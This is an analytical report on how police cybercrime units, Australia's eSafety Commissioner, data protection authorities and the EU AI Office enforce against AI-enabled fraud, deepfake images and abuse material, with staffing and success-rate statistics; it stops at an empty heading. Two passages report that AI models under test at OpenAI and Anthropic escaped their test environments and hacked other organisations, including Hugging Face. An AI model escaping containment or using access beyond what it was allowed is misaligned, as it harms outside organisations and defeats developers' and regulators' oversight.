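# Specialised public enforcement against AI harms: police units, online safety regulators, data protection authorities and AI offices

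## What enforcement against AI harms requires

Public enforcement against AI harms means that state bodies find and stop breaches of the law involving artificial intelligence. The harms include fraud, fake nude images, sexual abuse images of children and, since the summer of 2026, break-ins by AI models that got out of their developers' test environments. Four kinds of specialised body do much of this work: police cybercrime units, online safety regulators, data protection authorities and the offices that governments have created since 2024 for AI law.

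Enforcement capacity includes the staff, skills, money and procedures that a public body needs to detect and end breaches, as well as its statutory powers. In *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a comparison of misinformation laws around the world, African and Asia-Pacific countries scored highest on average for formal powers, but the most detailed examples of enforcement came from places that publish a great deal about it, particularly Singapore and the European Commission. The dataset has no consistent record of staffing, expertise or caseloads, so it cannot show whether the other countries enforce less or merely report less.

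### Who answers for the harm

The law can hold three parties responsible for a harm done with AI: the person who uses a tool, the service that offers it and the developer of the underlying model.

The familiar targets of enforcement are people who use AI to commit crimes. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, which summarises research with the Alan Turing Institute, reports that criminals use AI for financial fraud, phishing, romance scams and child abuse images. "AI-enabled crime" means offences in which the offender uses AI as a tool. These are usually old offences, since a fraud with machine-written messages is still a fraud. But AI lets offenders automate the work and do it on a larger scale, and police who pursue offenders one at a time can fall behind.

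Acting against a service can stop many users at once, without identifying any of them. Some services have little purpose other than harm, such as nudify websites and apps, which use AI to turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. From December 2026, the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that generate child abuse material or intimate images without consent. This is the newest prohibition in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Other services have lawful uses but must police the unlawful ones. eSafety (2026), Australia's online safety regulator, stated that the social network X and the chatbot Grok must both have systems to detect, remove and deter unlawful material, whether or not AI generated it.

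Developers are the furthest removed from most AI harms, and the law on their duties is the least settled. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act, after models at both companies left their test environments and hacked other organisations. Because the models were being tested, no customer was involved, but the companies may also be able to rely on the AI Act's exemption for research. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, though legal experts have questioned this reading.

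### Four kinds of body

A cybercrime unit is a specialised police or prosecution team that handles offences committed against computers or by means of them. It enforces criminal law against individuals and gangs, and courts can impose sanctions that include prison. The Council of Europe's *Specialised cybercrime units* (2011), a study of units in about twenty countries and territories, describes several types. Some investigate every kind of computer crime, others only examine seized devices, and central units may coordinate without investigating. More states now have cybercrime laws for such units to enforce. According to the Council of Europe, 134 states had brought their criminal law into line with the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, by December 2025, up from 70 in 2013.

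An online safety regulator is a civil authority that can order harmful content removed and require online services to run safety systems. The leading examples are eSafety in Australia and Ofcom in the United Kingdom. They act mostly against companies, although eSafety can also issue directions to a person who posts an intimate image without consent. The usual sanction is a financial penalty, which can reach A$54.6 million in Australia, according to the communications minister in The Nightly's *Big tech failing to detect sextortion with Australian cases continuing to rise*.

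Data protection authorities (DPAs) enforce the law on personal data, which in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They are independent of government and can act against any organisation that handles information about people, from a shop with a customer list to a company that trains a model on scraped web pages. They use administrative procedures and can order an organisation to change or stop what it does with the data, or fine it.

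The European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, are mainly responsible for AI systems already on the market, such as software that ranks job applicants.

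A specialised body has a mandate for one class of harm and staff who work on it full time. By contrast, a general police force handles all kinds of crime, and a consumer agency such as the US Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive practices across most of the economy. A mandate alone is a weak test of specialisation, though. The scoring scheme in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) distinguishes national policies that merely acknowledge a need for resources from those that set aside money and require technical, ethical and legal expertise. More specialisation is not always better. According to the Council of Europe study, sending every piece of digital evidence to the cybercrime unit creates backlogs, and by 2011 some countries had begun moving that work to ordinary forensic laboratories.

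### From complaint to appeal

*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) divides enforcement into five tasks: detecting bad conduct, developing tools to respond to it, applying them, assessing whether they worked, and changing them. This list suits an agency that learns over years. A single case follows a narrower sequence of detection or complaint, triage, investigation, decision, sanction, compliance and often appeal, and it can fail at any stage.

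Most cases start with a complaint, but many victims do not know they can make one, and others complain too late. eSafety's annual report for 2024–25 (eSafety, 2025) describes cyberbullying cases on services such as Snapchat and Instagram in which the material had often disappeared before an investigator could look at it. Investigating developers is harder still because they hold most of the evidence. OpenAI itself disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. If a developer kept such an incident quiet and the victim failed to trace it, a regulator would have nothing to start from.

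Triage sorts complaints by urgency and by whether the law covers them. Australia's scheme for adult cyber-abuse covers only material that someone posted with intent to cause serious harm and that an ordinary reasonable person would find offensive, menacing or harassing. The annual report estimates that about 10 percent of complaints met this test in 2024–25. The proportion was lower in tables that eSafety (2026) released under freedom of information law, at 123 of 3,642 complaints. The rest went no further under the scheme's formal powers. Triage can also take staff away from other work. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement*, based on interviews with 70 representatives of DPAs in all 27 member states in 2022 and 2023, describes authorities so short of staff that they often have to put complaints ahead of their other tasks.

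An investigator then has to establish who did what, which is hardest when the offender or the server is abroad. Police who need evidence from another country usually go through mutual legal assistance, a treaty process between governments that the Council of Europe study found slow. eSafety has a similar problem in civil enforcement against pornography and "leak" sites that have no contact point and hide their location.

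The next step is a final decision, which closes a case by finding a breach or none. Bristows' *Enforcement under the Online Safety Act* describes the stages that lead to one at Ofcom: the regulator makes an initial assessment, may open a formal investigation, issues a provisional notice, hears the company's response and only then publishes a "confirmation decision", which can carry a penalty. The *Online Safety Act 2023* allows the provisional notice once Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe that a provider has failed in a duty. These stages protect the company from a hasty ruling, but they take time. Some authorities take far longer than the law allows. Austria's data protection authority has six months to decide, but in noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU*, Max Schrems, the privacy campaign group's founder, says the usual wait is three years or more, even in trivial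 cases. Noyb brings many of those complaints and is not neutral, though its complaint statistics also show many cases waiting well beyond six months.

A sanction fails if it costs the offender less than the breach earns, or if the offender has no assets within reach. Content also stays up after an order unless the service complies. In 2024–25 eSafety sent services 44 formal notifications of adult cyber-abuse material, which did not compel them to act, and 66 percent led to removal. If a service ignores a binding order, the regulator needs a further power. Under Ofcom's *online safety enforcement guidance*, failure to obey a confirmation decision is itself a ground for enforcement.

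Appeals can overturn a decision or delay it. The privacy group noyb reports that Austria's administrative court takes several years to decide cases, although the legal limit is six months. Litigation also takes staff away from new work. eSafety issued none of the ten transparency notices it had planned for 2024–25, and gave legal challenges to its earlier notices as one reason.

In criminal cases, police investigate, prosecutors bring charges, and courts decide guilt and sentence. A case can therefore stall because the prosecutor cannot follow the evidence, even if the cybercrime unit investigated it well.

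### Staffing, expertise, speed and effect

Bodies this different need common measures, and four can serve for all of them.

Staffing covers both the number of full-time equivalents (FTE), where two half-time posts count as one, and the number of cases per FTE. Cases per FTE matters more, but it counts a complaint about a cookie banner the same as an inquiry into how an AI laboratory contains its models.

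Technical expertise is harder to measure. Useful signs are the number of staff with technical training and whether the enforcement body can test a system itself or must rely on the company's description. The main obstacle is recruitment. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), few fields have fiercer competition for talent than AI, and the EU and its member states add to it by hiring for their new oversight bodies at the same time.

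An enforcer's speed should be measured by both the time to first action and the time to final decision, because a body can be quick at one and slow at the other. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which oblige a company to supply documents or answers, on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By early December it had not issued a final decision. The result also depends on whether the count starts when the powers begin or when the harm is disclosed. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July and the Commission sent its request about it in October, so the first action on that harm took about three months.

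The most important measure of enforcement is whether it reduces harm, but this is also the measure with the poorest evidence. An output is something the enforcer does, such as issuing a notice, making an arrest or imposing a fine. An outcome is a change in the harm itself, such as fewer people defrauded or fewer fake nudes in circulation. The UK National Audit Office's *Performance measurement by regulators* (2016) gives three reasons why regulators find it hard to claim outcomes as their own: the companies they regulate deliver the outcomes, outside factors intervene, and results may take years to appear. Organisations therefore tend to measure whatever is easiest to count. The UK's Food Standards Agency found the same tendency to measure outputs when it researched how regulators measure their impact, and it found few mentions of formal evaluation. The Council of Europe study proposes judging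 a police cybercrime unit by its knowledge of cybercrime, its enforcement of the law, its investigations and the resulting convictions, and how far it is trusted, but a unit could do well on all of these while cybercrime increased.

Complaint numbers are a poor measure of outcomes. eSafety received 26 percent more cyberbullying complaints in 2024–25 than the year before. It put the rise down to greater awareness and more confidence in reporting, but more bullying would also have increased complaints.

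### What a success rate counts

The effect of enforcement is most often presented as a success rate, which depends heavily on the denominator, the number of cases one divides by. In an invented example, a regulator receives 1,000 complaints about fake nudes in a year. Investigators find that 600 fall outside the law or contain too little evidence. In 200 of the remaining 400, the image has gone by the time anyone looks. The regulator contacts platforms about the other 200, and they remove the image in 180. The success rate is 90% if one divides by the 200 cases raised with platforms, 45% with the 400 cases left after the first check, and 18% with all 1,000 complaints.

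| Invented example: what the 180 removals are divided by | Number | "Success rate" |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the regulator contacted a platform | 200 | 90% |
| Complaints that met the legal test | 400 | 45% |
| All complaints | 1,000 | 18% |
| All incidents, if one victim in ten complains | 10,000 | 1.8% |

The arithmetic in every row is correct. A minister can use the first row to judge how well the regulator persuades platforms, and a victim can use the third to judge what to expect from filing a complaint. Only the last row comes close to reflecting the size of the harm, and it relies on a guess about people who never came forward. The numerator is also open to dispute. If half the images reappear on another site within a month, the 180 removals fall to 90.

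Reported success rates also depend on which complaints are counted. In 2024–25, eSafety reported successful action in 90.3 percent of cyberbullying complaints, or 766 of the 848 in which it dealt with a platform. Against all 3,406 complaints it received, the rate is 22 percent. The annual report discloses this, and the lower rate is not necessarily fairer, since no regulator can remove a message that has already disappeared or that breaks no law.

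The same caution applies to comparisons between bodies. eSafety advertises a 98 percent success rate in getting intimate images taken down, while noyb's *Data Protection Day* reports that 1.3 percent of cases before European DPAs end in a fine. These rates count different outcomes over different sets of cases, so they don't show that one kind of regulator works and the other does not. eSafety's nearest published equivalent to the 98 percent figure, 96.2 percent for 2024–25, covers only cases in which it had finalised some action, and it counts referrals to the police as successes alongside removals. noyb's rate covers every case before the authorities and counts only fines, so a case in which a company corrected its conduct after a warning counts as a failure.

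## Police cybercrime units and AI-enabled crime

Police forces mostly deal with AI-enabled crime through teams that predate it. England and Wales offer the best evidence of how well this works, because HMICFRS, their police inspectorate, has examined the relevant teams several times since 2019. The two countries have 43 local forces and nine regional organised crime units. The National Crime Agency (NCA), which includes the National Cyber Crime Unit, leads the response to serious and organised crime across the United Kingdom, while the City of London Police leads on fraud.

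British police distinguish cyber-dependent crime, such as hacking, which is impossible without a computer, from cyber-enabled crime, such as fraud, which can also be committed offline. Cybercrime units concentrate on hacking and similar offences, but most known AI-enabled crime consists of fraud and sexual images. It therefore tends to go to fraud investigators or to the online child sexual abuse teams that every force has. A force with a strong cybercrime unit may still be poorly equipped to investigate these crimes.

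### From report to charge

A fraud case usually starts when a victim contacts Report Fraud, the national reporting service of the City of London Police, which passes selected cases to other forces. An abuse-image case more often starts when a technology company alerts the NCA, which assesses the referral and sends it to a local force. The NCA received 25,645 such referrals in 2019 and 72,161 in 2023, according to HMICFRS's *The policing response to the investigation of online child sexual abuse* (April 2026).

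AI adds to the volume at this first step by an unknown amount. According to the City of London Police, reports in which fraud victims named AI as a factor rose from 193 in 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26, and losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. The average loss per report rose from about £6,200 to £10,000. Investment fraud was the largest category, and typically involved a fake video of a celebrity recommending a trading platform. Some victims believed that criminals had cloned their voices to get past telephone banking checks.

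These figures depend on victims recognising AI, and they may miss a cloned voice or wrongly blame a deepfake, so part of the fivefold rise could be due to growing awareness. The 956 reports are also less than 0.1% of the roughly 1.46 million fraud and computer misuse offences in England and Wales in a year. That share almost certainly understates the use of AI, but the reports are not evidence that AI explains most of the growth in fraud.

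Police then triage cases. In abuse cases, officers use what they know about the suspect to assign a risk rating. The older of their two tools, the Kent internet risk assessment, scores previous offending, access to children and other behaviour, but covers only adult men. In November 2023, police chiefs and the NCA added a tool that also covers women and under-18s. In fraud cases, the average time for review, assessment and an update to the victim fell from 37 days to five between January and June 2026. Police now take first action much sooner, but this is only weak evidence that investigations have improved, because the update may only explain why they have closed the case.

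The urgency of an abuse-image case depends on whether a real child is in danger, and AI makes that harder to judge. When inspectors visited in 2025 for HMICFRS's *National Crime Agency*, the NCA was developing tools to recognise deepfake images so that its officers could put cases with actual victims first. Mistaking a generated image for a real one loses time, but the opposite error is much worse because it may leave a child with an abuser.

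Digital forensics is the slowest step. Officers search the suspect's home and seize phones and computers, and a forensic unit copies the contents under controlled conditions. Software then checks the images against the Child Abuse Image Database, a national collection of known material. If an image is already in the database, the software assigns its severity category, so an officer does not have to view it. If the image is new, specialists try to identify the child.

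AI-generated images undermine this shortcut. A newly generated image matches nothing in the database and resembles the first evidence of an unknown victim, so officers may search for a child who doesn't exist. They cannot set such images aside, because offenders also use AI to turn innocent photographs of real children into indecent ones. The database's quality checks depend on several officers grading the same picture, which cannot happen if only one offender held the image.

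Police units already had backlogs before AI-enabled crime emerged. Some forces took up to two years to examine a device, and one accepted only one phone per case at a time and could take up to 12 months to accept the next. Durham Police, by contrast, has an agreement that its forensic unit will finish examinations within nine months, and the unit can complete a high-risk case the same day.

Attribution means linking the offence to a person. In abuse cases, the devices in the suspect's home often provide that link. A fraud investigator may start with only a voice, a face, some messages and a payment. AI makes the first three less useful, since the voice may be a copy, the face may belong to a celebrity and a chatbot may have written the messages. Investigators can still trace accounts and payments, but this takes analysts, and the NCA is short of them. A senior officer in one regional intelligence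 team told inspectors that most investigations there had no analytical support.

Many investigations lead abroad, where the mutual legal assistance process is slow. Since the UK left the European Union, the National Crime Agency (NCA) has also lost full access to the databases of Europol, the EU's police agency. NCA liaison officers in other countries cannot open the agency's own intelligence system, so they email desk officers in Britain, who retype the information. One desk officer described the job as acting as a "post box". AI may increase the number of these cross-border cases, because gangs can use it to write messages to people whose language none of their members speak.

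Finally, investigators take the evidence to the Crown Prosecution Service. The difficulty in abuse cases is that reaching this stage can take over a year, which also affects how police treat suspects. One force used to seize devices from suspects it rated below high risk without arresting them, and interview them only after the forensic work, up to 12 months later. The suspects faced no restrictions during that time. The force changed its practice after the inspection. The law is seldom the obstacle in these cases. Existing legislation covers AI-made indecent images of children, and in April 2026 inspectors expected the Crime and Policing Bill to add offences of creating, possessing or supplying image generators for abuse.

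### Staff, skills and equipment

Inspectors had described many of these shortages years earlier. For HMICFRS's *Cyber* (2023), they visited ten forces, all nine regional units and the NCA between April and June 2019 to examine the response to cyber-dependent crime. Central government grants had allowed every force to build capability, but funding for new posts was due to stop after 2020 and funding for equipment and training after 2021. Only one of the ten forces had a plan that guaranteed its resources beyond those dates. Forces tended to set staffing by the budget available, and 17 forces could not reliably say how many cyber-dependent investigations they had carried out. About 30 percent of posts in the National Cyber Crime Unit were vacant. The inspectors concluded that 43 forces acting independently could not respond effectively, and wanted the government to consider a national police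 response.

The specialist workforce did not shrink when the grants ended. IT Brief UK's *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (2026) reports an analysis by the law firm Forbes Solicitors, which compared Home Office staffing data with offence figures from the Office for National Statistics. Over five years, the number of specialist staff rose by 31 percent, while fraud and computer misuse offences rose by 88 percent.

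| England and Wales | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and computer misuse offences | 774,537 | 1,458,704 | +88% |
| Economic and cybercrime staff (FTE) | 2,488.2 | 3,258.5 | +31% |
| of whom cybercrime | 870 | 1,288.5 | +48% |
| of whom economic crime | 1,618.2 | 1,970 | +22% |
| Offences per member of staff | 311 | 448 | +44% |

The firm advises clients on criminal matters and used the analysis to argue for more police resources, but the arithmetic is simple and the underlying data are official. The last row shows how much more selective police have to be, not their caseload, since they investigate only a fraction of these offences. Economic crime teams, which would handle most AI-enabled fraud, grew at less than half the rate of the cybercrime teams.

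Child abuse teams have faced an even steeper rise. Forces received 12,469 referrals from the NCA in 2023 and 20,704 in 2024, an increase of 66 percent. The inspectorate does not say how many involved AI. Its April 2026 report draws on visits to forces between 2021 and 2025, so it largely describes weaknesses in teams that were already overloaded before the newest image generators appeared.

In one police force, some officers carried 30 to 54 cases each. Another force had 81 referrals awaiting action, some more than a year old, and had not checked whether the suspects had since become more dangerous. The country had no national course for investigators of online child abuse, and officers often told inspectors that they felt badly equipped for the job. Some forces lacked the triage equipment that lets officers check a phone on the spot and leave harmless devices behind. Others had large backlogs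 of images not yet uploaded to the national database, which made the database less useful to everyone.

Some forces were coping better. Cheshire Constabulary limits its specialists to about ten investigations each, checks on the welfare of anyone who exceeds that number, and had no overdue work when inspectors visited in 2024. Northumbria Police trains staff to examine devices at the scene, so fewer go to the laboratory. All 43 forces work under the same law, so the differences come from staffing and management. Improvement has been slow. Between the two rounds of inspection, the number of formal areas for improvement in these teams fell only from 28 to 26, and two forces received the more serious "cause of concern", which none had received in the first round. By the end of 2025 the inspectorate had closed both of those and 11 of the 26 lesser findings. HMICFRS's *Police response to online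 child sexual exploitation leaving children at risk* described the same pattern after an earlier inspection in 2023. Forces were generally good with very high-risk cases but too slow with the rest.

The NCA is better placed to take on difficult cases. When inspectors visited between February and June 2025, it had about 5,950 staff and a budget of just over £1 billion. Its workforce had grown by 21 percent since 2020. The inspectors rated it good at investigating serious crime and praised its use of specialist cyber, financial and covert tools that police forces do not routinely have.

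The inspectors judged the National Crime Agency's IT infrastructure, for which the agency and the Home Office share responsibility, unfit for purpose. Most officers used at least two laptops, and some used four, because the agency could not move data automatically between security levels. Staff kept cases in up to 50 different ways, including spreadsheets, because they did not trust the official system. The agency spends around 80 percent of its IT budget on keeping old systems running, according to Police Professional's *NCA spending 80% of IT budget maintaining legacy systems, HMICFRS warns* (2026). It asked the government for AI funding, which it estimated would save £5.5 million a year and bring £42 million in productivity gains, but the 2026–27 settlement did not include it.

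Extra staff have not solved the problem of volume either. The NCA bureau that receives child abuse referrals grew by 50 percent in each of two years and still had a backlog. Officers from two other teams were spending a fifth of their time helping it, and the agency acknowledged it could not sustain such growth.

Fraud investigators received the largest recent increase in posts. In its 2023 fraud strategy, the government said that fraud made up over 40 percent of crime but received less than 1 percent of police resources. It promised £100 million for law enforcement, part of which paid for the National Fraud Squad, a network of 500 posts, 400 of them new, in the City of London Police, the NCA and the regional units. The Home Office commissioned the research company Ipsos to evaluate the network, and Powell, Stellmacher and colleagues (2026) report the results in *National Fraud Squad (NFS)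 process evaluation*.

The evaluators interviewed 51 people between November 2024 and February 2025. Interviewees credited the squad with better coordination and more proactive work against the most serious fraudsters. They also said new investigators needed one to two years to reach full capacity, because forces were slow to release recruits, vetting took a long time and most recruits had never done proactive fraud work. The national cell that was meant to supply the squad with intelligence had many vacancies, so fewer cases reached the investigators.

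This is useful evidence about how long it takes to build a specialist unit, but weak evidence about whether the unit works. All 51 interviewees worked for organisations that received the money. The evaluators did not check the interviewees' accounts against performance data, and the study did not set out to measure the squad's effect on fraud. The squad's own indicators for the City of London Police and the regional units count recruits, arrests, charges and seized assets, all of which are inputs or outputs. A Home Office official told inspectors that the NCA's performance framework also concentrated on outputs, such as disrupted gangs, rather than outcomes.

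### The proposed AI crime taskforce

*AI and Serious Online Crime*, a March 2025 paper by Joe Burton of Lancaster University, Ardi Janjeva of the Alan Turing Institute and their co-authors, proposed an AI Crime Taskforce inside the NCA's National Cyber Crime Unit. The taskforce would collect data from all UK police forces on how criminals use AI, work with companies and the security services to make that use harder, and speed up the police's own adoption of AI tools against criminal networks. The paper also recommended using police intelligence in the testing of AI models, so that developers could find out which criminal requests their models still fulfilled. It describes criminal use of AI as being at an early stage but accelerating. The four-month study relied on consultation and interviews with officials, police and companies in the UK and Europe, so it is better evidence of what practitioners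 feared than of how much AI-enabled crime there was.

The NCA promised to "closely examine" the idea (Digital Watch, *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning*), but it does not appear to have created the taskforce. The government has instead given parts of the job to other bodies. PoliceAI, a new national centre for AI in policing, is to lead the police response to AI-enabled crime, including deepfake intimate images, through a Policing AI Threat Hub (UK government, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*). A separate Online Crime Centre, under the Home Office and the NCA, was due to start in April 2026. *Home Office and NCA to lead new online crime squad* (Markson, 2026) describes it as a partnership in which police, intelligence agencies and companies share data to stop online fraud at scale.

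The threat hub comes closest to what Burton and his colleagues wanted, but it is part of a centre with a much broader purpose. Much of PoliceAI's first-year programme is about efficiency, including trials in up to ten forces of software that sorts and summarises digital evidence. If the trials succeed, the software could do more for AI-related cases than a new taskforce would, because examining devices is the slowest part of such cases. The government forecasts savings of millions of hours a year, but the trials have not yet tested this forecast.

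In another planned reorganisation, a new National Police Service would absorb the NCA, according to WiredGov's *Police.AI*. The UK government's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* gives the new service overall responsibility for fraud, economic crime and cybercrime. This would bring policing much closer to the national response that inspectors called for after their 2019 visits, but specialist teams may have to change employers and systems while referrals are still rising.

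### Europol and South Korea

Burton and his colleagues also asked for a working group on AI-enabled crime at Europol, which by then had coordinated one large case. Europol analyses data and helps national forces act together, but it does not make arrests. In that case, Operation Cumberland, Danish police arrested a man in November 2024 who made AI-generated child abuse images and charged users a token sum for a password to the website where he shared them. Investigators identified 273 suspects through his customers. By the time Europol announced the operation in February 2025, police in 19 countries had arrested 25 people, searched 33 homes and seized 173 devices.

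Investigators can gain a lot by catching a site's operator, as in this case, where one arrest exposed hundreds of customers. But each suspect then needs a search, a forensic examination and a prosecutor in his own country, and police had arrested fewer than one in ten by the time of the announcement. Europol said the lack of national laws on AI-generated material had made the investigation especially difficult, a problem British police did not have.

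In August 2024 the discovery of Telegram channels full of fake sexual images of students, teachers and other women caused a national outcry in South Korea. In a campaign against deepfake sex crimes from 28 August 2024 to 31 March 2025, police caught 963 suspects and detained 59 of them. The suspects included 669 teenagers, 72 of whom were under 14 and too young for criminal punishment. The Kent risk tool on its own would have covered few of these suspects. Parliament also made it a crime to possess or watch such images, with up to three years in prison.

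Identifying offenders became easier when Telegram began to cooperate. In January 2025 Korean police announced the arrest of the leader of a network that had abused more than 200 victims, many of them minors, and said it was the first time Telegram had given them data for an investigation. French prosecutors have treated a large company as a suspect in their criminal inquiry into X, which police did not have to do in the Korean or Danish case.

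Police have continued the campaign as part of a wider effort against online sexual crime. From November 2024 to October 2025 they recorded 4,413 such offences and caught suspects in 3,411 of them, or 77 percent. Deepfakes were the largest category, with 1,553 offences, and more than 60 percent of the deepfake suspects were teenagers. The two campaigns overlap by five months, so their totals cannot be added.

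Measured by outputs, this is the strongest police record against AI-enabled crime in any of these countries. It is less clear whether it has made deepfakes rarer. Police recorded 180 deepfake offences in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024, when the scandal and the campaign encouraged victims to come forward. Because reporting changed so quickly, the actual number of offences could have risen or fallen.

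## Australia's eSafety Commissioner

South Korea's police led the response to fake sexual images, but in Australia much of the work falls to a civil regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), which cannot arrest anyone. eSafety enforces the Online Safety Act 2021. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, holds an independent office, but the communications regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), supplies the staff, according to ACMA and eSafety's *Annual report 2024–25*.

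eSafety works in two ways. It can act for one person, by getting abusive material taken down and sometimes by pursuing whoever posted it. It can also act on a service, by making the company run systems that protect all of its users. The first approach relies on victims to complain. The second does not, but eSafety has to establish that the company has broken a rule.

### Acting for a person

Australians can complain to eSafety about cyberbullying of a child, cyber-abuse of an adult, or image-based abuse, which means sharing or threatening to share an intimate image of a person, real or faked, without their consent. Under a fourth scheme, anyone can report illegal material, such as child abuse images and terrorist videos.

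An investigator first checks whether the complaint meets the legal test for its scheme. In 2024–25, 74 percent of complaints about image-based abuse met the test, compared with 41 percent for child cyberbullying and 3 percent for adult cyber-abuse.

If the material is still online, the investigator usually contacts the platform. The mildest option is a complaint notification, which has no legal force. eSafety uses it to alert the platform to the material and ask for a check against the platform's own rules. eSafety (2026) explained that it had dropped the older name, "informal request", to make clear that it was not directing platforms to act. A service provider notification has a basis in the Act, and eSafety can send one only if the material meets the legal test, but the platform may still decline. Only a removal notice obliges the platform to take the material down.

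eSafety has released yearly counts of these steps, which show how seldom it uses the binding one.

| 2024–25 | Complaints | Met the legal test | Informal notifications | Service provider notifications | Removal notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child cyberbullying | 3,406 | 1,389 | 806 | 107 | 2 |
| Image-based abuse | 6,279 | 4,636 | 775 | 0 | 1 |
| Adult cyber-abuse | 3,642 | 123 | 219 | 44 | 6 |
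| Illegal and restricted content | 19,800 | not published | 1,217 | 0 | 8 |

eSafety issued two removal notices in response to the 1,389 cyberbullying complaints that met the test. Across all four schemes, it sent about 3,000 informal notifications and 17 removal notices.

eSafety's explanation is that platforms usually remove material once they know about it, so a formal notice is unnecessary. For cyberbullying the evidence supports this. In the nine months to March 2026, 96 percent of 248 service provider notifications led to removal, according to eSafety's *Key Issues Brief* (2026), a set of notes for a Senate hearing that May.

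The explanation is less convincing for image-based abuse. About a quarter of the 911 complaint notifications in the same nine months, or some 237, did not lead to removal, yet eSafety issued no removal notices under the image-based abuse scheme. Most of the failures involved the pornography and leak sites mentioned earlier. These sites are hard to serve with a notice because they hide who hosts them, so the binding power is least useful where most notifications fail.

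Removal notices do not always work either. eSafety issued 48 under the illegal content scheme in those nine months, mainly for footage of the December 2025 attack at Bondi Beach and of other violence. X blocked the Bondi footage for Australian users, but a fringe website left it up.

eSafety can also act against the person who posted the material. Between 2021–22 and the end of 2025 it issued 14 remedial directions, which require someone who has shared an intimate image to take specific steps. In the most serious cases it asks the Federal Court for a penalty. In September 2025 the court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 plus costs for posting deepfake images of several high-profile Australian women on a website called MrDeepFakes.com, as eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women* reports. Rotondo admitted posting the images, and the website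 has since shut down.

The penalty is large for an individual, and eSafety sought it partly as a warning to others. But the case concerned one identifiable man within reach of an Australian court. Korean police caught 963 suspects in seven months. A regulator that must bring a civil case against each offender cannot work on that scale. eSafety refers suspected crimes to the police.

### Staff and caseload

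eSafety had 239.77 full-time equivalent staff on 31 December 2025, according to the organisation chart that eSafety published. Its investigations branch, which handles complaints, had 39.61. Another 19.60 worked in the branch for industry compliance and enforcement, and 13.85 in a separate Enforcement Taskforce that eSafety set up in June 2025. Together these teams made up about 30 percent of the office. Most of the other staff worked on education, communications, research, policy and administration. The legal team, at 13.8, was larger than any of the four teams that handle complaints.

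Dividing the complaints of the previous six months by the staff of each team gives a rough caseload.

| July to December 2025 | Staff (FTE) | Complaints | Complaints per FTE | Complaints per FTE that met the legal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-based abuse | 9.0 | 3,930 | 437 | 307 |
| Child cyberbullying | 7.9 | 1,801 | 228 | 62 |
| Adult cyber-abuse | 7.0 | 2,666 | 381 | 10 |
| Illegal and restricted content | 9.9 | 14,648 | 1,480 | not published |

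Across the whole investigations branch, this comes to about 580 complaints per person in half a year. The load on investigators is higher because the staff figures include managers. Complaints also vary in difficulty. A report of illegal content may be only a link that an investigator can check in minutes, while a child's cyberbullying complaint may require conversations with a family and a school.

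The adult cyber-abuse team received about three complaints per member per working day, but only ten complaints met the legal test over the six months. The largest group, about 40 percent, concerned defamation, which the scheme does not cover, and eSafety is looking at public education to reduce such complaints. A better filter at the point where people complain would help this team more than extra staff. By contrast, most of what the image-based abuse team receives is covered by the law, so a staff shortage would affect it directly.

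Complaints are rising while the number of staff stays flat. In the nine months to March 2026, complaints about image-based abuse were 39 percent higher than a year earlier, and complaints about adult cyber-abuse 66 percent higher. At the end of April 2026 eSafety had 236 staff, slightly fewer than in December. Its operating budget, including its share of the communications regulator's funding, is A$66.5 million for 2026–27 and falls to about A$54.5 million by 2028–29 under current plans. Most of the fall comes from the end of temporary education and victim support programmes, so it need not reduce enforcement. But the plans include no increase to match the rise in complaints, and since December 2025 eSafety has also had to enforce the ban on social media accounts for under-16s.

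Technical expertise is harder to judge. The chart lists eight staff for data, information management and AI, in the branch that runs the office's own technology, and no team for testing AI systems. eSafety told the Senate that it can seldom tell which AI tool produced an image, because the images carry no distinctive marks. This matters little for nudify services, which advertise what they do, but would matter more for a general chatbot such as Grok. eSafety has been investigating Grok's developer, xAI, since January 2026.

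### The 98 percent removal rate

In September 2025 eSafety said its success rate in removing image-based abuse material was "up to 98 per cent". Later that month, when it announced the Rotondo penalty, it put removals for the previous financial year at "over 85%". By July 2026 it was telling victims of sexual extortion that it had a 98 percent success rate in getting intimate images removed, without the words "up to". The closest figure in its annual report is the 96.2 percent discussed earlier, which covers only some of the cases.

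The most detailed figures are those eSafety prepared for the Senate. In the nine months to March 2026, 74 percent of complaint notifications about intimate images led to removal, as did 87 percent of the 23 service provider notifications. The rate was 79 percent for notifications about particular web addresses, including partial removals, and 69 percent for those about user accounts.

The rate is lower still when measured against all requests for help. The notifications produced roughly 690 removals in a period when eSafety received 6,664 reports, or about one for every ten. This measure is too harsh, because 43 percent of the reports concerned threats to share an image that had not been posted, so there was nothing to remove. Without those, the figure is about 18 per 100 reports. This is still approximate, since one report can lead to several notifications, and some victims get the image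 removed by going to the platform first.

All of these figures come from eSafety and cover only the address or account the victim reported. An outside check would search other sites for copies some weeks later, because automated sites scrape and repost such images. A victim whose image is on a site that eSafety can contact should expect about a three-in-four chance of removal, which is still a useful service but much less than the 98 percent figure suggests.

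### The ruling on informal requests

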